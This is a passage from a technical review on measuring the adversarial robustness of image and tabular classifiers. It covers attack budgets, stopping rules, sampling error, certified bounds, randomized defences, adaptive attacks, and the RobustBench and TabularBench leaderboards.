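How an attack uses its budget can matter as much as the budget's size. APGD works with a fixed ε, so AttackBench has to run it at several values of ε within the same 2,000 passes. When the limit was on the sum of all changes to an image (ℓ1), APGD's original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored only 26%. The ART version used five random starts instead of one, which left too few passes for the smaller values of ε. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use this case to warn testers to check an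 attack's code before relying on its results.

AttackBench (Cinà et al.) covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers and leaves gradient-free attacks to future work. Its computing limit would be a poor choice for search attacks because it would stop Square Attack after 2,000 of its 5,000 queries and MOEVA after 20 of its 100 generations.

Giving every attack the same budget is a fair way to compare them, but it can waste computation when they are run as a suite. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) set one total budget and use a greedy algorithm to divide it among the attacks. Like AutoAE, the algorithm repeatedly picks the option with the largest gain relative to the computation it adds, but it measures the gain in optimality and the computation in queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. For example, to score an increase from 200 queries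 to 1,000 for one attack, it divides the gain by the 800 added queries.

Some attacks received only 100 or 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, because longer runs rarely found smaller changes. Scionis and colleagues tested the resulting suites on 13 models not used to choose the attacks. For ℓ2 changes, a suite with 4,000 total queries matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ1 changes, the suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

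### Longer runs of CAA

By default, CAA gives CAPGD 10 iterations and MOEVA 100 generations. Simonetto and colleagues varied one of these budgets at a time on their 20 networks.

More CAPGD iterations helped only a little. The largest reported drop in robust accuracy between 10 and 100 iterations was 3.5 percentage points, on WiDS with TabNet, though the paper's table shows a fall from 5.3% to 1.6%, or 3.7 points. On the 15 networks outside CTU-13, going from 10 to 20 iterations lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and going from 20 to 100 lowered it by only another 0.2. On the five CTU-13 networks, the number of iterations made no difference.

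These figures are for CAA as a whole, so they don't show how many fewer rows go on to MOEVA when CAPGD runs longer.

More MOEVA generations sometimes had a much larger effect. Simonetto and colleagues write that they reduced robust accuracy on only 4 of the 20 networks. Their table shows smaller drops on others too, such as from 11.0% to 0.3% on URL with TabNet. In all, robust accuracy fell by more than 1.5 points on 12 networks between 100 and 1,000 generations. The four that they name had the largest drops, of 14 to 94 points. Two of them were CTU-13 networks (robust accuracy in per cent):

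| Network on CTU-13 | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The longer search would have been practical. MOEVA took 98 seconds on RLN with 100 generations, so 1,000 would take about 16 minutes if the time grows in proportion. The default budget would save a tester about 15 minutes but lead them to conclude that a completely vulnerable network was robust.

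Running MOEVA for more generations did not always make the attack stronger. On Lending Club with TabTransformer, robust accuracy rose from 7.9% with 100 generations to 10.5% with 1,000. Part of the rise may be random variation. MOEVA may also have found valid adversarial examples and later dropped them from its population. A tester can avoid such losses by saving every successful example as soon as the attack finds it.

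### When is a run long enough?

A common stopping rule is to increase the budget until the result barely changes. On the RLN network, this rule would have stopped the attack far too early. Going from 50 to 100 generations lowered robust accuracy by only 1.8 points, but going from 100 to 200 lowered it by another 69.9.

Robust accuracy can stay flat while an attack steadily lowers the classifier's scores, because a row counts as broken only once its score crosses the classification threshold. Suppose the score for "botnet" starts at 0.98, the threshold is 0.5, and the search lowers the score by 0.004 per generation. The score is still 0.58 after 100 generations, so an attack stopped there fails, though it would succeed after about 120. If most rows behave similarly, robust accuracy hardly changes for 100 generations and then drops sharply. This would fit the results Simonetto and colleagues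 reported on CTU-13 in 2021, where MOEVA was still slowly lowering the classifier's scores at 100 generations.

A tester should therefore also track the margin of the surviving inputs, as Square Attack does. On tabular data, only rows that satisfy the constraints should count. The cross-entropy loss can be a misleading measure of progress. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new gradient attack, gives an example with two altered versions of one image. The classifier still labelled the version with the higher loss, 1.196, correctly, because it gave the correct class a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong class only 20%. It mislabelled the version with a loss of 1.057, giving the correct class 35% and a wrong class 57%.

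The margin can also level off too early if the search is temporarily stuck. A more direct check is to run a much longer attack on a few randomly chosen survivors. On RLN, 200 generations broke about three quarters of the rows that had survived 100, so a longer run on five random survivors would have had about a 99.9% chance of breaking at least one. If a longer run breaks none of $m$ randomly chosen survivors, and $m$ is at least 30 or so, the tester can be 95% confident that it would break at most about $3/m$ of all survivors. For $m = 30$, that limit is 10%.

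Raising the perturbation limit can also help show whether an attack is failing. When Simonetto and colleagues raised ε from 0.5 to 5 and kept the default budgets, robust accuracy stayed at 94.0% on RLN and 95.3% on STG, and fell only to 86.5% on TabTransformer. Athalye and colleagues listed this lack of change as a warning sign of a failing attack, and for RLN it was correct. The sign is less reliable on tabular data, though, because domain constraints may rule out the changes that would fool the network, however large ε is. STG may be robust under these constraints, or the attack may need an even longer search or a different one.

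### AutoAttack's running time

Longer runs take much more computing time on large image classifiers. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports AutoAttack's running times on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor for the two CIFAR-10 models that then led the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack took about 114.6 hours on the leading model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, and 177.0 hours on the runner-up, by Amini and colleagues. The second run took 54% longer even though it made slightly fewer passes per image, so each pass must have been slower.

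The search accounts for a large part of this computation. On a smaller CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues, AutoAttack averaged 5,344 forward and 1,322 backward passes per image. About 68% of the images survived, and each used all 5,000 of Square Attack's queries, which averages to roughly 3,390 forward passes per image over the whole test set. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, Square Attack accounts for about 42% of the total. Even if the gradient attacks took no computation, the full suite would be only about 2.4 times as fast.

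### Cheaper gradient attacks

The Constraint Relaxation Attack (CR), by Pan and colleagues, lets a gradient attack leave the ε-ball for a while, so that it can get around local optima. It first runs PGD to find the most promising wrong class, then starts again from the original image and aims for that class. The run has stages of 30 steps, and the step size α halves at the start of each stage. With a limit of 8, the first stage has a step size of 4 and goes as follows:

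1. For 10 steps, the attack may change each value by up to 12, which is ε + α.
2. For the next 10 steps, the limit is 8 again.
3. For one step, the limit is 4, or ε − α, which pulls the image back towards the original.
4. For the last 9 steps, the limit is 8.

After every step, the attack also makes a copy of the image, cuts the copy's changes back to the original limit of 8, and checks how the classifier labels it, so every success respects that limit. CR restarts up to five times, but after the first run it continues only with images whose margin is already small.

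Pan and colleagues compared CR with AutoAttack on 105 models from RobustBench. CR reduced robust accuracy further on 95 of them, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. The differences in robust accuracy are small. For example, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and 73.59% under CR.

On the model by Cui and colleagues, CR broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed on 10 of them every time, so CR's extra successes are not just luck.

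The relaxation explains little of the speed-up. When Pan and colleagues removed it and changed no other settings, CR gave a robust accuracy of 73.71% on the model by Bartoldson and colleagues, the same as AutoAttack. Most of the speed-up probably comes from trying fewer target classes, stopping at the first success and leaving out Square Attack.

The reported number of backward passes also needs checking. The printed algorithm runs at least 150 gradient steps on each surviving image. On the model by Cui and colleagues, the survivors alone would bring the average to at least 101 backward passes per image, but the reported average is 62. The program may stop early in ways that the printed algorithm does not show.

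CR is a gradient attack with no search component. Pan and colleagues show that it can match the full AutoAttack on RobustBench models, but most of these models are adversarially trained, so Square Attack adds little. This result is not evidence that CR would work on a model with gradient masking. Pan and colleagues suggest that CR complements AutoAttack, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods, uses the two together.

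Replacing AutoAttack's gradient attacks with CR and keeping Square Attack would make the suite about 2.2 times as fast on the model by Cui and colleagues, by the same conversion as before. CR alone would be about 35 times as fast as AutoAttack, but most of that speedup would come from skipping Square Attack.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, make a more modest change. Their attack, called Variant A+, needs only one run per image, compared with nine for targeted APGD. It uses the cross-entropy loss to initialise the attack, spends a few steps moving away from the tenth most probable class, and then continues with the untargeted DLR loss. These are three of their tests on an H100 graphics processor, each with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers):

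| Dataset, WideResNet-28-10 | Untargeted APGD with DLR | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.23% in 276 s | 67.44% in 275 s | 67.29% in 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.59% in 216 s | 38.94% in 215 s | 38.81% in 1,241 s |
| SVHN | 66.21% in 739 s | 64.72% in 742 s | 64.02% in 4,965 s |

On CIFAR-10, Variant A+ is seven times as fast as targeted APGD and misses about 15 more images out of 10,000. The largest gap in their tests is 0.70 points, on SVHN. They recommend using Variant A+ in place of APGD with DLR inside AutoAttack, which would keep Square Attack. Variant A+ saves time only if the tester drops targeted APGD. Running both on CIFAR-10 took 2,080 seconds and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.04 points compared with targeted APGD alone.

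### Fewer inputs or shorter attacks?

Testers without enough time for a full run can attack fewer inputs or run shorter attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does both, running AutoAttack on a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB. It justifies the shorter runs by arguing that vulnerable images usually break early and that extra steps rarely break the others. That may be true of its models, but the RLN network shows that it isn't a safe general rule.

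The two savings lead to different kinds of error. A random sample can give a figure that is too high or too low, and the tester can calculate the likely size of the error. If $p$ is the robust accuracy and $n$ the number of images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 2,500 images and a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1 percentage point. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true value. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 validation images, which would give a standard error of 1.6 points at the same robust accuracy. Shorter attacks, by contrast, nearly always make the classifier look more robust, and there is no formula for how much.

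### Dividing eight hours

Suppose a tester has eight hours on one processor and 10,000 test images, of which the classifier labels 9,000 correctly. A gradient attack on all 9,000 takes one hour and leaves 6,000 unbroken, so robust accuracy is 60% so far. A full search takes 36 seconds per image and would need 60 hours for all the survivors. She could divide the eight hours like this:

| Stage | Images | Time |
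|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | all 9,000 | 1 hour |
| Full search | 600 random survivors | 6 hours |
| Search with ten times the budget | 10 random images that survived the full search | 1 hour |

Say the full search breaks 30 of the 600 images, or 5%. She can expect it to break about 5% of all 6,000 survivors, which gives a robust accuracy of 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. Let $r$ be the share of test images that survive the gradient attack, $q$ the share of sampled survivors that the search breaks, $m$ the sample size and $M$ the number of survivors. The standard error is

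$$r\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)} = 0.60\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{600}\times 0.9} \approx 0.005 .$$

A full search of all survivors would therefore probably give a result between 56% and 58%. This range covers only the error from searching a sample of the survivors. The 10,000 test images are also a sample, so the 57% has a standard error of about 0.7 points as an estimate for new images of the same kind.

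Running the gradient attack on every image makes the estimate much more precise. If the tester instead spent the first seven hours running both attacks on a random sample, she would test about 1,030 correctly classified images, and the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

She should report both 59.7% and 57%. The 59.7% is an upper bound on the robust accuracy for these test images, because the attacks have already broken 3,030 of them. The 57% is an estimate of the robust accuracy after the full search. If the search had broken none of the 600, she could be 95% confident that searching the rest would lower the 60% by no more than about 0.3 points.

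She uses the last hour to check whether the full search was long enough. If none of the ten images breaks, up to about 26% of the images that survived the full search could still break under the longer one. This limit is weak, but it would rule out a collapse like the one on RLN. If several break, the standard budget is too small, and she should use the longer search on fewer images.

She could also spend the six hours of search on all 6,000 survivors, with a tenth of the full budget for each. Every success would lower the upper bound, and she might find more adversarial examples than in the sample, which would be useful for retraining the model. However, she would not know how many more images the full search would break.

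## How far can the resulting robustness figure be trusted?

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a tester needs other evidence to judge how close that bound is to the true value. For a few models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. For the rest, the tester must look for signs that the attacks missed something, such as measured robust accuracy that rises when the attacker gets more freedom.

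### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input alters its correct label. The share of test inputs with a certificate is the certified accuracy, and the true robust accuracy $R^{*}$ lies between it and the attacks' figure:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ R^{*}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy under attack}.$$

For the MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are 93.32% and 93.96%. This leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided, meaning they have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. The robust accuracy reported before AutoAttack was 96.38%, which left 306 images undecided.

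The simplest way to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take, calculates the range of every value in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the class scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be, because the method treats values as independent when they are not. Suppose a value $h$ inside the network can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the correct class's score is $3h$, and the other class's score is $2h + 0.3$. The scores then range from 1.2 to 1.8 and from 1.1 to 1.5. These ranges overlap, so the method finds no certificate. But the difference between the scores is $h - 0.3$, which is always at least 0.1, so the label never changes. Practical versions avoid this error in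 the last layer, but similar errors build up in earlier layers.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, the method used to train the MNIST model. It combines interval bounds with CROWN, a slower method that uses linear functions to bound the network more tightly. Networks trained this way are easier to certify.

Most image classifiers have no such close lower bound. Calculating the exact robust accuracy within an ε-ball is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, and exact methods do not scale to large networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Faster certificates often fall far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification. When Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, networks trained for certificates could not yet match adversarially trained ones on datasets such as CIFAR-10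 with large perturbation limits. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network whose robustness she can prove and one that is probably more robust.

A certificate could also help with tabular data. Domain constraints only remove rows from the ε-ball, so a proof that holds for the whole ball also holds for every valid row in it. However, the certified lower bound on robustness might be far too low if most of the ball is invalid.

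### Raising the perturbation limit

Every change allowed under a small perturbation limit ε is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε increases. If the measured robust accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA at four values of ε. On four of their 20 networks, robust accuracy rose clearly between ε = 1 and ε = 5 (all figures in per cent of the attacked class):

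| Dataset and architecture | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | Missed at ε = 5, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Lending Club, VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Lending Club, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 10.4 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

On Lending Club with STG, the result at ε = 1 implies that at most 38.5% of the rows can be robust at ε = 5. After CAA at ε = 5, 48.9% still counted as robust, so CAA missed adversarial examples for at least 10.4% of the rows. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.6 points.

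CAPGD's step size may be part of the cause. Its first step is twice ε, or 10 at the largest limit, and it has only 10 iterations to shorten its steps. Its random starting point also lies further from the original row, where valid rows may be rarer.

The tester can correct this error without running another attack. If an attack breaks an input at one limit, she should count that input as broken at every larger limit.

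The contradiction appears only at ε = 5, ten times the limit in CAA's main results. Between 0.25 and 1, the figures for these four networks fall as ε grows, as they should. This does not prove the figures correct, because an attack that misses the same rows at every limit also passes the test.

On MNIST, testing with a very large perturbation limit can reveal that an attack is too weak. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier gives that square a single label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note that the attacks in the published tests of a defence by Li and colleagues failed to bring accuracy to 0% even at this limit, and conclude that those attacks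 were too weak.

### Classifiers with random components

Some defences add random noise to the input or to the network, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. This changes what robust accuracy means. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image on 10% of runs. A tester who runs the unchanged image 22 times and counts any error as a successful attack will record a success about 90% of the time.

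Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in the defence by Li and colleagues. They repeatedly added random changes to MNIST images, and after a few thousand trials accuracy had dropped below 50%. This happened because the classifier's own scores varied widely at random, not because the classifier was sensitive to noise in the image.

A fairer measure is the average accuracy over several runs on the same modified inputs. Croce and Hein used five runs. The attack also needs an average, because the gradient changes from run to run. If $r$ stands for the random choices inside the classifier, the attack estimates the gradient of the average loss from $n$ draws:

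$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\mathcal{L}_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{r_i}(x).$$

With AutoAttack's 20 draws, the random error in the gradient is about 4.5 times smaller than with one draw, but each step takes 20 times as much computation.

FAB is unsuitable for randomized classifiers because it looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. The altered inputs lie on the decision boundary or just past it, where a slight variation in the classifier can restore the correct label. One model by Grathwohl and colleagues had 63.07% accuracy under FAB but 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test randomized defences.

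Averaging an attack's gradient over a defence's random noise is not enough if the attack maximises the wrong quantity. A defence by Roth and colleagues adds noise to each input many times and rejects the input if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. It can detect inputs from PGD, which the classifier tends to label with abnormally high confidence, and inputs from attacks that look for the smallest change, which lie abnormally close to the decision boundary. Averaging PGD's gradient over the noise keeps its results away from the boundary but does not reduce the classifier's excessive confidence in them.

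Tramèr and colleagues solved this by imitating ordinary images. They picked an unmodified image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an allowed version $z$ of the original with nearly the same logits:

$$\min_{z}\ \lVert g(z) - g(x_t) \rVert_2^2 .$$

These inputs look normal to the detector because the classifier's confidence in them is normal. The classifier mislabelled all of them, and the version of the detector with a single noise source caught 17%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

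### Attacks written for one defence

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if its designer builds it after the defence is complete and, within the threat model, uses everything known about that defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to a machine-learning test set, which developers should not use to improve their model.

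The main objection to a fixed suite is that it cannot adapt in this way. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all of them below the published claims. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one from an earlier defence without asking whether it suited their own. No single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. (Yao and colleagues later automated part of the work.)

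A stronger attack can lower the robustness figure substantially. AutoAttack left 18.50% robust accuracy on the discontinuous CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with the same defence and reduced its robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

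They first plotted the scores around a few images. The scores stayed almost constant over tiny distances and then jumped, even when the image changed by less than 0.1%, so the gradient at one point described only the plateau around that point. Their attack therefore estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random points around the image and repeated this for 100 steps.

That comes to 2 million evaluations per image, hundreds of times as many as AutoAttack uses. A fixed suite could hardly run that many on every model, and someone had to look at the scores to see that this model needed so many.

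Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and Simonetto and colleagues recommend CAA for tabular models in the same way. A fixed suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, so readers can compare results from different papers. The results of adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of whoever writes them, so a developer who makes little effort to break her own defence gets a better robustness figure than one who tries hard.

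The 13 case studies support this reply as well as the objection, since most of the failed evaluations had included adaptive attacks. A fixed suite of attacks can disprove a claim of robustness but not confirm it. For a new version of ordinary adversarial training, the suite's figure is probably close to the best estimate anyone can find. For a defence with a new component, the developer should treat the figure as a starting point and spend most of her effort testing that component.

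### RobustBench

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists two figures for each image classifier. One is robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which allows models to be compared under the same attack. The other is the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has reached, which is a better upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. In the 2021 version, the three best CIFAR-10 models had 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and the best known attacks lowered these figures by at most 0.06 points. The differences between these models were much larger than that, so both figures gave the same ranking.

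Croce and colleagues keep the comparison meaningful by excluding three kinds of classifier:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input
- classifiers with random components
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop for every prediction, which makes gradients very expensive or hard to compute

The RobustBench leaderboard generally excludes models that have zero gradients with respect to the input, randomise the forward pass or run an optimisation loop during inference. "RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark" argues that these features often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably across such defences. The exclusions make the leaderboard more reliable, but its small errors on the included models are little evidence of how accurate the same test would be on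 the excluded ones.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this after studying the network by Xiao and colleagues, which was then the only leaderboard model with the warning. The warning is a reason to investigate but does not prove a large error. On the certified MNIST model, robust accuracy was 0.91 points lower under Square Attack than under the best gradient attack, which would probably trigger the warning, yet AutoAttack's figure is within 0.64 points of the true value.

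Repeating the test with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on the attack's starting points and other random choices. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. But repeated runs can agree closely and still all overestimate robustness. On CTU-13 with VIME, the standard deviation over CAA's five runs was 4.7 points, but a longer search lowered robust accuracy by about 40 points.

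*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticises it for covering only models built to be robust, so that readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy these models give up. It adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the gap in ordinary accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. Other recent criticism, such as that of Pan and colleagues, concerns AutoAttack's running time and the few adversarial examples it misses.

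Errors in robust accuracy can also affect research on other questions. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compares defences against attacks that reconstruct the faces in a model's training data. It finds that, in a linear fit, robust accuracy predicts almost all the differences in leakage between several of these defences ($R^2 = 0.95$). If the attack used to measure robust accuracy missed many more adversarial examples on one defence than on another, the estimated relation would change.

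### Adversarially trained tabular models

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA on networks that they had trained with adversarial examples from PGD. These are eight of the 20 networks, with accuracy in per cent before and after CAA:

| Dataset and architecture | Standard training: clean | Standard training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
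| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.9 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| Lending Club, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| Lending Club, VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| Lending Club, STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| Lending Club, TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| URL, TabNet | 93.4 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 91.8 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 |

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer on the Lending Club data and hardly at all for VIME. On three of the other networks, clean accuracy collapsed. TabNet on Lending Club mislabelled every row before the attack began, so its robust accuracy of 0% doesn't show that CAA is strong. STG's robust accuracy fell by 41.5 points, almost entirely because the network mislabelled more rows without any attack. CAA still failed on 78% of the rows that the network labelled correctly, compared with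 81% before adversarial training.

The last two rows may hide the opposite problem. All these figures cover only the class that Simonetto and colleagues attacked, such as phishing addresses. A classifier that called every address phishing would have 100% clean and robust accuracy on this class under any attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's clean accuracy rose to 99.5% on URL and from 79.7% to 98.4% on WiDS. The network may have improved, or it may now assign far too many examples to the attacked class. Its accuracy on legitimate addresses and surviving patients would show which.

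### TabularBench

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built a leaderboard for tabular classifiers, modelled on RobustBench, with CAA as the standard test. They trained the same five architectures, with both standard and adversarial training, on the original data alone and on six versions with artificial rows added. This gave 70 models for each of five datasets. The leaderboard draws on more than 200 evaluations.

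With standard training, clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On Lending Club, the correlation between the two was 0.15 with standard training and 0.76 with adversarial training. No kind of artificial data was best in every case. Cutmix, the simplest method, which mixes half the features of two rows from the same class, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. On the URL data, some networks with artificial rows and standard training were more robust than adversarially trained networks without them.

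The comparison also supports including domain constraints in the test. Among models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints and robustness to attacks that respected them. A developer who chose among such models by testing them without the constraints could therefore pick one that is less robust to attacks that respect them.

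The fifth dataset, Malware, describes programs by 24,222 features, most of which appear in every constraint. CAA lowered the accuracy of the five networks with standard training by at most 2 points, and Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust. But both of CAA's attacks would probably be weak here even if adversarial examples were common. CAPGD, the gradient attack, becomes less effective when constraints involve more features. The search attack relies on random steps, and with this many features a random step changes the loss by only about 1/156 as much as a gradient step of the same length. The small drop in accuracy is therefore as consistent with a failed attack as with a robust classifier.

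TabularBench lists a robust accuracy of 94.1% for the RLN network with standard training on CTU-13, but another test has shown that this figure is wrong. CAA succeeds on every row when its search runs for 1,000 generations. A leaderboard that uses one fixed search budget will keep showing such an error until somebody submits a stronger attack.

The benchmark also appears to contain a copying error. For STG on WiDS with standard training, it gives VIME's figure of 50.3% instead of the 63.8% in the original CAA paper. Simonetto and colleagues also move models with collapsed accuracy to an appendix, so the main comparison alone does not show how often adversarial training fails.

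### What should a report of a robustness test state?

A single percentage does not give readers enough to run any of these checks. A useful report would include:

- **Threat model and data.** The distance, the limit and every domain constraint, as well as which inputs the tester attacked. Clean accuracy should cover all classes, including those she did not attack.
- **Attacks and software.** The version of each attack and of the libraries it uses. Croce and colleagues found that library versions alone changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points.
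- **Budgets.** The steps, queries, restarts and generations for each attack, and the result of a much longer run on some of the surviving inputs.
- **Seeds.** The number of runs and how the tester combined them. For a deterministic model, an input that any run breaks is broken, so combining the successes gives a better bound than averaging the accuracies. For a randomized model, she should report the average and its spread.
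- **Results for each attack.** The robust accuracy under each attack alone, at least on a sample, and the number of inputs that only one attack broke. Readers can then see whether search did suspiciously well.
- **Validity checks.** A separate program should test every claimed success on the original model and confirm that it respects the limit and the constraints.
- **Attempts to adapt the attack.** What the tester tried against the particular defence, including what failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually described only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how to find one.

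The tester should also publish the adversarial examples, so that readers can check them without repeating an attack that may have taken days. On a deterministic model, checking an example takes a single run of the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or examples to the developers of all 13 defences, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.
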